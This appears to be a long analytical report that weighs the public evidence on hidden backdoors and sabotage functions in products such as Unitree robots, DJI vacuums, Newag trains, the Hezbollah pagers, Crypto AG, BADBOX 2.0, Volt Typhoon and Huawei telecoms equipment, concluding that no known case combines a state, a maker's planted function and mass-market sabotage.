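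Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports very different views on whether the backdoor was deliberate. Makris said he and his fellow researcher could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance backdoor or whether the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called it "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security", but offered no evidence of intent beyond the researchers' findings.

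In a statement that TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* reproduces, Unitree argued that a backdoor differs from a vulnerability in "concealment and intent", and that the Go1 had neither. The company said that users could log in to the robot and see the service among its files, and that the service's online terms mentioned the security risks. It also said that the service existed to demonstrate remote control to customers, and that the robot was offline unless the owner connected it. Unitree blamed hackers for illegally obtaining the management key, which it said a third-party cloud provider had stored.

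The test is sensible and close to Thomas and Francillon's definition, but Unitree doesn't clearly pass it. An owner could find the file by searching the robot's computer, but that is different from being told about the function. The terms were on the remote service's own website, so a customer who never meant to use the service would have had little reason to read them. It is also hard to see why a demonstration feature should start on every robot at every boot. On the other hand, engineers do leave demonstration features switched on, and a company that wanted to hide a surveillance tool could have chosen something less obvious than a commercial product with its name on the files.

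The timing of Unitree's response does little to show whether the flaw was deliberate. The researchers raised their suspicion with the company on Twitter in December 2023, and nothing seems to have happened for more than a year. After they published and sent an email in March 2025, Unitree changed the key within about two days and shut the service down on 29 March. The company may have ignored the first warning, or nobody responsible may have seen it.

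The evidence here goes one step further than in the Contec case. Access existed, the documents supplied with the robot did not mention it, and Unitree admits installing the service. The dispute is only about its purpose. Nobody has published evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Unitree's statement accuses hackers of altering data on a user's machine, but this may only refer to Makris and Finisterre, who tested the flaw on each other's robots.

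Six months later, the same two researchers disclosed an unrelated Bluetooth flaw that affected several newer Unitree models, including humanoids. They had contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and called both answers "equally bad". Unitree said at the end of September that it had completed most of the fixes.

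For the robot's owner, Makris is right, because a backdoor and an accidental flaw both let a stranger in. The distinction matters more to a government choosing a remedy, because a careless company can improve, whereas one that plants backdoors will presumably hide the next one better. A run of separate, crude mistakes suggests carelessness, much as British officials attributed serious defects in Huawei's telecoms equipment to poor engineering. It isn't strong evidence, since a company can be both careless and dishonest. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, has separately found Unitree robots sending undisclosed operating data to servers in China. He also points out that researchers study Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so its record may look worse than those of makers whose robots few outsiders have examined.

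### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

The DJI Romo is the clearest case of a security flaw in the group. Its servers let Azdoufal use the token for his own vacuum to get into strangers' vacuums. The press called this a security breach, and Azdoufal, who found it, never alleged a backdoor.

DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that a routine internal review in late January 2026 identified a "backend validation issue" in its home app, which also affected some of its portable power stations. Two independent researchers then reported the same fault through its reward programme, as DroneDJ (2026) also notes. Someone who wanted to spy on homes would have little use for a battery, so a general mistake in how the servers checked ownership is the more plausible explanation.

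DJI handled the disclosure less well. A spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the vulnerability, shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's review unit, were still sending him data. DJI had not yet applied the first patch to all its servers, according to DroneXL (2026), whose writer recalls a similar premature announcement in 2017. After the February patches, Azdoufal could still view the camera of his own Romo without its security code. DJI later paid $30,000 for the report, according to Tom's Hardware.

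A company's false reassurance is a reason to distrust its statements, but companies often give false reassurances about ordinary bugs too. The evidence shows only access, the first step, although the US ban on foreign robots appears to cite the incident.

### Radios that nobody has shown

In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters. One of the two said the experts had also found such devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Neither would name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not establish how many units the experts had examined.

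If the report is accurate, it matters more than most findings about inverters, because a cellular radio would bypass the firewalls that electricity companies use. Someone abroad might still be able to reach an inverter after its owner had unplugged the network cable.

However, a radio on a circuit board may be an unused part, because manufacturers often use one board in several products. It might have no SIM card and no software to run it. An investigator would need to know whether the radio had an active connection, what it sent and to whom, and whether it could issue commands to the inverter. The Reuters report doesn't include this information. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know what their equipment could do. China's embassy in Washington objected that the Americans were stretching the idea of national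 security to smear China's achievements.

Later statements have lent the claim some weight but added little evidence. Green Power Denmark, an energy trade group, said the same month that inspectors had found unexplained components on imported circuit boards meant for energy equipment, but it did not accuse the supplier of malice. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration took the report seriously enough to advise road agencies to check solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden radios. But nobody appears to have published a teardown that names a product, so outside engineers cannot test the claim as Claroty tested CISA's.

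The public evidence therefore reaches the second step only if one trusts the two sources and the agencies that repeated the claim. A government may have good reasons to keep a teardown secret, such as protecting the people who obtained the equipment, so the secrecy isn't grounds for dismissing the claim. But an unpublished finding is hard to correct, because outsiders can't point out an innocent explanation, even one as simple as a line in a manual.

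### The trains that failed in rival workshops

The strongest evidence of a deliberately hidden function comes from Poland and involves a domestic manufacturer. In 2022 SPS, an independent workshop, was overhauling Impuls electric trains that the Polish company Newag had built for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS reassembled the trains according to the documentation, but they would not move. Their computers showed no problems, but the motors got no power.

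SPS hired three members of the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, who extracted and compared the software from trains that ran and trains that did not. In December 2023 they presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. They reported that the software contained code that disabled a train after it had stood still for a long period. Some versions included the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors and locked a train that spent long enough at one of them. Other code produced a false compressor fault from a particular date. The researchers also found an undocumented way to clear the lock from the driver's cab.

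A programmer can accidentally leave out a check on who owns a vacuum cleaner, but it's very hard to see how anyone could accidentally enter the coordinates of a rival's depot. An anti-theft lock, like the one that presumably stopped the stolen harvesters in Chechnya, would not need to single out repair shops. The train lock also hid what had happened from the railway by imitating a breakdown. The condition that triggered the lock provides most of the proof that it was deliberate, which is why the researchers could say so much more about purpose from code alone than Makris and Finisterre could.

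Newag denies ever putting anything into its software to cause deliberate failures. It called the accusations slander by competitors and suggested that hackers had interfered with the trains. Tampering is possible in principle, because a copy of the software taken from a train does not identify who wrote it. But the researchers reported similar conditions in the software of trains belonging to several operators, so a hacker would have had to reach all those fleets and make changes that helped Newag win repair work from its rivals.

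The evidence that the case reaches the third step is strong, although Newag contests it. The trains that stopped show that the function was used. The motive appears to have been commercial, as with the iLife vacuum and probably the Deye inverters, and nobody has suggested that a state was involved.

Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority also began looking into the matter. When the researchers gave an update at the same congress in December 2024, the civil case was ongoing and no court had decided who wrote the conditions. A copyright ruling might not settle that question, since a court could find that the researchers copied Newag's software unlawfully without determining how the coordinates got into it.

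## Documented cases of access or sabotage prepared in advance

Whoever wrote the code that immobilised Newag's trains probably did so to get repair work. Criminals used malware known as BADBOX 2.0 to take over millions of cheap Android devices, many of them before sale. Governments worry about espionage and military sabotage, and some of the operations they fear have happened. Israel blew up thousands of pagers and radios it had sold to Hezbollah. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, had access to American infrastructure for years but did little with it.

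### Pagers and radios for one customer

Mossad began by getting booby-trapped walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015. For nine years Israel used them only to listen to Hezbollah's conversations, though it also had the option of blowing them up.

In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to stop using smartphones, saying Israel had infiltrated them. A few months later the group bought pagers that carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo had not made them but had licensed its trademark, for $15 a pager, to BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm that The New York Times later reported was a front for Mossad. Gold Apollo's founder recalled that BAC's payments were "very strange" and came through the Middle East. Taiwanese prosecutors concluded in November 2024 that no Taiwanese person or company had taken part.

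Mossad marketed the pagers as an ordinary product, using videos it had produced itself. The videos also attracted customers with no connection to Hezbollah, so Mossad quoted them high prices and offered Hezbollah a low one.

Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah took apart some of the pagers it had bought, and may also have X-rayed them, without finding the explosive. Israel reportedly killed a Hezbollah member who had become suspicious and destroyed a scanner that was being sent to test the pagers. According to Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, Hezbollah then sent three pagers to Iran for inspection, and Israel brought the attack forward.

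On the afternoon of 17 September 2024 the pagers exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria, and the radios exploded the next day. The Lebanese government counted 42 dead, at least 12 of them civilians. An estimated 3,500 to 4,000 people were injured, many of whom lost fingers, hands or eyes. Israel had meant the radios to be the main attack, but most of them were still in warehouses. Israel says it had sold Hezbollah more than 16,000 of the radios.

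Mossad could choose who bought the pagers, but not who would be holding or standing near one when it exploded. Iran's ambassador to Lebanon lost an eye. Lebanon's health ministry said most of the wounded arrived at hospital in civilian clothes, so doctors could not tell whether they belonged to Hezbollah. UN human rights experts condemned the attack as indiscriminate and said it violated international law.

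The operation satisfies all five steps of evidence, including the link to a state, because Netanyahu confirmed Israel's responsibility that November. It proves that a state can hide a weapon in a working consumer device and that a wary customer can miss it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary manufacturers, because Mossad set up its own supplier and used a respectable brand name, so no established company had to betray its customers. Knowing the product's apparent origin would not have helped Hezbollah much either, since it carried a Taiwanese name and came with Hungarian paperwork.

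### The Swiss company that the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a manufacturer with decades of history and hundreds of employees, betrayed its customers. Most of what the public knows comes from an internal CIA history and a parallel German one, which The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained and reported on in February 2020. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Post's account.

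The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, became rich making portable cipher machines for American troops in the Second World War. In 1951 he had dinner in Washington with William Friedman, a cryptologist acting for US intelligence, and they reached what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding". Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and sell older, weaker models to everyone else. In return the Americans would compensate him for lost sales, paying as much as $700,000 in advance.

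At that stage Hagelin was only holding back his better products, and nobody had tampered with the machines. That changed in the 1960s, when electronic circuits replaced gears and he needed outside help to keep up. In 1967 the company launched an electronic machine whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. From then on Crypto made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for the rest. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners' names.

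The firm's owners and a handful of managers knew that the machines had been weakened, but almost nobody who built or sold them did. Only one member of the new board was aware of the CIA's involvement. The sales staff believed that the equipment was sound, including a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992. Juerg Spoerndli, an engineer who spent 16 years at the company, described the moment when "you realize that you cheated these clients".

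Crypto sold to more than 120 countries according to the Post, or more than 100 according to Swissinfo. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The 40 per cent figure comes from documents that the people who ran the operation wrote to record a triumph, so some caution is sensible. The CIA and the BND would not comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

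The NSA had to intercept the messages itself, because the Crypto AG machines did not send anything to Washington. The weakened encryption only made the messages much quicker to read. An owner who monitored a machine's traffic for odd connections, as the iLife owner did, would have found none. The weakness allowed spying but not sabotage, since it gave the CIA no way to switch the machines off.

The Soviet Union and China never became customers of Crypto AG, because they suspected its ties to the West. Others had grounds for suspicion too, since documents released in the 1970s showed the friendship between Hagelin and Friedman, and the arrest in Iran caused a scandal. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 and kept quiet, according to *The report of a Swiss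 investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the summary of a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings. The service used what it had learned to read foreign messages itself. The Germans, worried about exposure, left the partnership in the early 1990s, but the CIA carried on until 2018, when it sold the company's assets.

Crypto was probably not the only company to sell weakened encryption devices. According to a fact sheet that the same committee received in 2007, many manufacturers built weaknesses into the devices they sold to some customers, and the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak equipment to Swiss government agencies and at least two private firms, including the bank UBS.

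The committee concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because it can inspect and influence only products developed and made in Switzerland. The Omnisec case only partly supports that advice, since the company was Swiss and sold the weak devices to its own government. The defence ministry did find and fix the problem, which supports the committee's point about inspection more than its point about nationality.

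### Television boxes that came with malware

BADBOX 2.0 is a *botnet*, a network of infected machines that someone else controls remotely. It consists of low-cost consumer devices, such as television streaming boxes, tablets, digital projectors and car entertainment systems, that run the open-source version of Android without Google's security certification.

*Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025), a report by HUMAN Security, the security firm that uncovered the botnet, describes three ways the malware could reach a device. Some devices had it installed when the buyer opened the box. Others fetched it from a server the first time they started. Some owners downloaded it later with apps from unofficial marketplaces, so not every infected device was backdoored in the factory. The apps that carried the malware generally did what they promised, so owners had little reason to suspect anything.

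In January 2025 HUMAN Security estimated that the BadBox 2.0 botnet had more than a million devices, over a third of them in Brazil. By July Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the total at more than 10 million. Growth and different counting methods may each explain part of the gap. All the affected devices HUMAN Security examined came from mainland China, and it saw traffic from them in 222 countries and territories.

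To make money, the operators loaded hidden advertisements, made the devices click on others, and sold access to victims' home internet connections, which let criminals make their traffic appear to come from those homes. The malware had almost no dormant period, because on many devices it started running as soon as the owner switched them on.

The operators used their access to millions of homes for advertising fraud, but they could install any software they liked. Google's legal complaint warns that the botnet could spread ransomware or knock websites offline, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet*.

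It is less clear who planted the malware and whether the manufacturers knew. HUMAN Security identified four cooperating groups. One supplied servers, another developed the backdoor, and a third, which Trend Micro had already reported on, sold access to the infected connections. The fourth was LongTV, a television-box brand owned by a Malaysian media company, whose pre-installed apps secretly loaded advertisements. If HUMAN Security is right, at least one brand's own software was used in the fraud. Other manufacturers may have been victims. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* describes a similar infection. Because the infected firmware carried valid signatures, the researchers who found it thought it highly probable that the malware had entered while the firmware was being built. They concluded that the tablet companies "may have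 been unaware" of it.

HUMAN Security discovered BADBOX 2.0 while monitoring what was left of an earlier botnet, BADBOX, which it had exposed in 2023. In the spring of 2024, its researchers found new servers with a list of infected apps, many of them labelled for particular device models. They bought the matching devices and confirmed that the malware was on them. The FBI warned the public in June 2025 in *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, and Google sued in July. The Hacker News (2025) describes the defendants as several groups, each responsible for a different part of the business.

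Google's lawsuit had 25 unidentified defendants. In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, published a screenshot that seemed to show the control panel of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet and its seven users. Krebs linked two of the accounts to people at a Beijing app company. The screenshot came from a rival gang, which had apparently added itself as one of the seven users. Krebs' source said the gang could use this access to load its own malware onto the television boxes. This evidence doesn't connect BADBOX 2.0 with the Chinese government, but if a rival gang could get into the control panel, an intelligence service presumably could too.

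### Footholds in American utilities

Volt Typhoon got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment already connected to the internet, so it did not need to plant anything in a product before sale. It then used stolen passwords and left little malware to find. The victims were organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, some of them in Guam, a US territory with large military bases. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory that the NSA and FBI also signed.

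The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. Their public evidence was the group's behaviour, since they had no intercepted order to show. Spies usually take information, but once inside, these intruders did very little except look around and periodically collect new passwords to keep their access. They chose small utilities that had little worth stealing but served larger organisations or important places. In at least one case they reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

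That is reasonable evidence of preparation, though not of a decision to attack. A government could want such access as a threat, or as an option it hopes never to use. Other Chinese hackers have continued traditional espionage, most famously in the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telecoms companies. But TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described a wider shift in Chinese activity from spying towards preparing for disruption.

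China denies all of it. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has repeatedly said that the United States invented Volt Typhoon to distract from its own hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. The intelligence services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the United States in attributing Volt Typhoon to China. American officials also reportedly took remarks by Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 as a tacit admission.

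Microsoft and the US agencies first described the group in May 2023. Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years, pre-positioning for future attacks* (2024) reports that the intelligence services detected it with help from a contested surveillance tool. Shortly before the 2024 advisory, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of small office and home routers that the hackers had used to hide the origin of their traffic. Many were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

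No public evidence suggests that the makers of this equipment helped the group. Cisco and Netgear are American companies, as are Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix, whose products the advisory lists among the group's common means of access. The best-documented Chinese preparation for sabotage therefore used American-brand equipment, and a ban on Chinese routers would not have prevented it.

### The cases compared

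| | Pagers and radios | Crypto AG | BADBOX 2.0 | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controlled the access** | Mossad | The CIA and BND, then the CIA alone from the early 1990s | Several linked criminal groups | Hackers working for the Chinese state, according to the US and its allies |
| **Whether the maker knew** | Mossad was in effect the maker of the pagers, and the owner of the brand apparently did not know | The owners and a few managers knew, but most staff did not | Unclear for most brands, though one brand reportedly took part | No sign that any maker knew |
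| **Who was exposed** | One chosen buyer, plus bystanders | Governments, with weakened machines for some and secure ones for others | The general public | Chosen infrastructure operators |
| **Time unused** | Nine years for the radios as weapons, and about five months for the pagers | Almost none, as spying went on for decades | Almost none | At least five years in some networks, with no known sabotage |
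| **Purpose** | Eavesdropping, then killing and injuring | Spying | Fraud | Preparing to disrupt services, as US agencies assess it |
| **How it came to light** | The devices exploded | Journalists obtained secret histories | Researchers were watching an older botnet's servers | Investigations of break-ins, and intelligence work |
| **Scale** | About 5,000 pagers and, by Israel's count, over 16,000 radios sold, with 42 dead | Customers in more than 120 countries | Estimates from over 1 million to over 10 million devices | An unpublished number of organisations and hundreds of hijacked routers, with no known casualties |

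### Drones that Russia never bought

Like the pager attack, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb depended on long, secret preparation. Planning took about 18 months. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed.

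Russia had not bought these drones, and nobody had hidden a function in equipment that its air force relied on. The weapons were in lorries outside the fence, so an engineer who examined every foreign product on the bases would not have found them. The attack is a good reason to protect aircraft and inspect lorries, but it gives a government almost no evidence about whether to trust a foreign drone on sale in a shop.

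### Whether any case has all three features

The restrictions stem from a fear that a state will carry out sabotage through hostile access that a manufacturer has planted in a product anyone can buy. None of the four cases has all of these features. The pagers were never really on the open market. Crypto AG sold only to chosen customers, and the purpose was spying. BADBOX 2.0 reached the public, but its operators were criminals seeking money. Volt Typhoon prepared for sabotage without any manufacturer's help.

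The closest candidate outside the four comes from Iran. In April 2026 Iranian state media alleged that networking equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and MikroTik had rebooted or gone offline during American and Israeli strikes, although Iran had already disconnected itself from the global internet. They called this evidence of "deep sabotage" and speculated that a satellite or a timer might have triggered hidden firmware. If true, this would probably be the first case with all three features. But Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has verified the claims, and Iran has an obvious interest in making them. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had confirmed in March that American cyber and space operations disrupted Iran's communications. Those operations could explain the failures without any planted function, since all four companies' products have had well-known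 security holes and an attacker already inside Iran's network would not need the global internet.

Two earlier spying cases involving some of the same companies are partly similar, because somebody deliberately tampered with products on general sale. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had intercepted Cisco routers in transit without Cisco's knowledge, fitted them with surveillance implants and sent them on. Cisco later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses to make interception harder. In 2015 Juniper found code in its own firewalls that it said it had not authorised, and that could let an attacker get in and read protected traffic.

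States have also committed sabotage through products that anyone could buy. In 2017 hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file taxes, and hid a backdoor in its updates. In June, some weeks after the first of those updates, they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, a program that wiped computers across Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. Estimates of the damage run to about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems, which also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments again blamed Russia.

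NotPetya has two of the three features and half of the third. The backdoor arrived in M.E.Doc's own updates, but the evidence suggests that the attackers hacked the software's maker rather than worked with it. The Viasat attackers did not need a backdoor, because they used the operator's ordinary ability to manage its modems. Sorting suppliers by country would not have helped in either case, because M.E.Doc was Ukrainian and Viasat American, and neither would have looked like a hostile supplier to its customers.

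In the commercial shutdowns, unlike the other cases, the maker appears to have acted deliberately. Deye's inverters stopped because Deye had designed them to, and there is strong evidence that Newag also acted deliberately, but no one has shown that a state was involved in either case. Each part of the feared combination has therefore happened somewhere, often together with one of the others.

The gap in the record is stronger evidence against large-scale sabotage than against sabotage at a few chosen sites. Large-scale sabotage is difficult to hide. If thousands of identical inverters or robots failed at once, engineers would take them apart, and many of them would work for governments eager to publish the result. It is therefore fairly safe to say that no state has yet triggered a maker's planted function across a popular product. A few failures at chosen sites would be much easier to miss.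 The Polish railway, for example, thought its trains had ordinary faults until a workshop paid hackers to examine them.

The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence about functions that nobody has used. Hezbollah carried the booby-trapped radios for nine years. Crypto AG's customers had grounds for suspicion, but proof came only after half a century, through a leak. The intruders in American utilities went unnoticed for five years, although the owners were free to inspect their networks. Of the four cases, only BADBOX 2.0 came to light because private researchers examined the products. Its operators were using it constantly, which left a trail.

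States have also had few occasions to use such a function. One that can disable a whole product line can probably be used only once, since every buyer would then remove the product, and a government would presumably save it for a serious war. China, which makes most of the disputed products, has not fought a major war since 1979, so the absence of Chinese sabotage of this kind is weak evidence either way.

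Another possible reason why nobody has found one is that planting a function in a product for the general public has major drawbacks as a way to attack somebody. Engineers have to keep the secret, a single discovery could ruin the company's exports, and the product also reaches people the state doesn't want to harm. Mossad had to turn customers away, and the CIA had to keep two versions of its machines. Volt Typhoon avoided these problems by exploiting other people's mistakes. A sensible intelligence service might therefore seldom plant functions in mass-market goods, especially if its government could order a manufacturer to use the ordinary update channel instead.

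## Telecoms equipment: the evidence behind the restrictions

Foreign telecoms equipment has the longest public record because governments restricted it years before they turned to drones, robots or inverters. Nearly all of that record concerns Huawei, a Chinese company that became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE.

### Why network equipment is sensitive

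A mobile phone call goes first to a base station, the radio equipment on a nearby mast. From there it travels through routers and cables to the core, a group of computers that identifies subscribers, routes their calls and keeps track of which mast each phone is near. Someone who controlled a base station could cut off service to a neighbourhood, while control of the core would make it possible to cut off the whole network or track a minister's phone around the country.

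Encrypted messaging apps hide the content of a conversation from the network, but the network equipment can still record who contacts whom, when and from where. Ordinary calls and text messages are encrypted only on their way to the network, so the carrier's equipment can access their content. The same equipment could be used for both spying and sabotage.

Network equipment has a built-in wiretapping function because most countries require carriers to be able to copy a suspect's calls when the police have legal authority. Manufacturers build this function, called *lawful interception*, to published standards. Carriers also often pay the manufacturer to help maintain the equipment remotely for the ten years or so that it stays in service.

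### The House report of 2012

In October 2012 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House intelligence committee published the results of an inquiry into Huawei and ZTE. In *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012) concluded that China had the "means, opportunity, and motive" to use telecoms companies for malicious purposes. They said the US government should keep both companies out of its systems, and urged private carriers to buy elsewhere.

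The committee's inquiry was mostly about the companies. Investigators asked for documents on ownership, funding and ties to the Chinese state and the Communist Party, and found the answers evasive. The committee did not attempt a full review of flaws in the equipment, which it said was beyond its expertise. It reported that American companies had seen odd incidents involving Huawei or ZTE equipment, but did not name those companies, explaining that they feared for their contracts and their own investigations. It put further material in a classified annex.

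The published report discusses at length whether the Chinese state could pressure the two companies, but it contains almost nothing about any function in a product. It gives evidence only of access, the first step, which every equipment supplier has. Reuters reported later that month that a separate review ordered by the White House had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China, although the reviewers worried about security holes that hackers could use.

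Both companies and Chinese officials rejected the committee's findings (Burt, 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). ZTE pointed out that Western suppliers also made equipment in China, and said the committee should investigate all of them. The US government has since moved toward this view, with rules that depend on where a product comes from.

Much less is public about ZTE's own equipment. In May 2012 the company confirmed that one of its phones sold in the United States, the Score M, had a hole that gave full control of the phone to any program supplying a password written into its software. Somebody had written this undisclosed function on purpose, but it was in a phone rather than network equipment, and nobody showed that a state had wanted it. ZTE later pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions on Iran, which damaged its credibility but is not evidence about its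 equipment.

In April 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised carriers to avoid ZTE altogether. Part of its reasoning was that Britain already used a lot of Huawei equipment, and that the arrangements for managing that risk would not work with a second Chinese supplier.

### Inside the Banbury centre

The best evidence about Huawei's products came from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which the company opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could study Huawei's source code, the human-readable version of its programs, and test equipment on replicas of British carriers' networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approved the programme of work, and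 its chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters in China was interfering, and never reported a major concern.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. A year later the board gave only "limited assurance", because the centre had found serious problems in how Huawei wrote and maintained its software.

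The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* covers 39 product evaluations and several hundred vulnerabilities and issues. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, weak encryption and software that a malformed message could crash. Some remained from earlier versions that the centre had already criticised. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board described as a budget for activities not yet specified.

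The other findings are less reliable if the software the centre inspected was not the software Huawei shipped. Equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a *build process* produces from source code. To check that it had inspected the right source code, the centre needed to build the binary itself and get an equivalent of the one Huawei shipped. In 2018 it could not do this at any useful scale because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. Some of Huawei's build machines still contained leftovers from previous jobs. The NCSC therefore could not be confident that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks. By the end of 2019 the centre had completed this comparison for eight product builds.

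The flaws found in 2019 were worse. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed broadband lines, which forced carriers to take "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault in doing so. The centre normally told Huawei's headquarters about a flaw at the same time as the NCSC and the carriers. But in at least one case that year, the NCSC judged a vulnerability to be of national significance, and Huawei had to wait for the full details while Britain protected itself. The number of reported problems rose well above the 2018 figure, though the NCSC put this down to better inspection and some particularly bad components.

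In both years the NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and wrote that it did not believe they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited the 2019 vulnerabilities in Britain.

The British findings establish only access on the steps of evidence. Hundreds of vulnerabilities could have let "a range of actors" into a network, and the published reports do not describe any of them as a concealed function. That counts in Huawei's favour, because few companies have let a foreign government's experts read so much of their code for so long. But the NCSC's statement covers only the defects the centre found, and the centre could not always confirm that the software it examined matched the software in use. China could also have exploited the vulnerabilities, whoever was to blame for them. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required manufacturers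 to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.

By then Britain had already decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, and the immediate reason was American sanctions rather than the inspections. In January 2020 Britain had allowed the company a limited role. In May the United States tightened sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that the NCSC doubted it could still vouch for some of the redesigned products. In July the British government told carriers to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre had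 reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality.

### A diagnostic service in Vodafone's routers

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone, Europe's biggest phone company, had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. The story, which TechCentral republished, relied on internal Vodafone documents from 2009 and 2011 and on unnamed people involved in the matter.

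The best-documented part of the Vodafone case concerns Huawei's home internet routers. In October 2009 Vodafone staff listed 26 unresolved bugs in them, six of which they rated critical. They also objected to a Telnet service, an old way to control a device by sending it typed commands over a network. Some manufacturers use Telnet to manage their routers, but Vodafone did not allow it. In early 2011 Vodafone's Italian business asked Huawei to remove the service, and Huawei said it had done so. Further tests showed the service could still be started. Huawei then refused to remove it completely, saying it needed Telnet to configure and test the routers during manufacturing, and offered to disable it afterwards. Bryan Littlefair, Vodafone's head of information security, wrote that his main concern was Huawei "agreeing to remove the code, then trying to hide it", and then refusing to take it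 out.

The two companies gave a much milder account in public. According to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, Vodafone said that Telnet was a common diagnostic tool that "would not have been accessible from the internet", and that there was no evidence of unauthorised access. Huawei denied concealing backdoors and said it had corrected the problems at the time. Bloomberg's sources disputed this, saying vulnerabilities lasted beyond 2012 and also affected Vodafone's businesses in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal. Both companies had reasons to play the matter down, since Vodafone relied on Huawei's low prices and opposed a ban.

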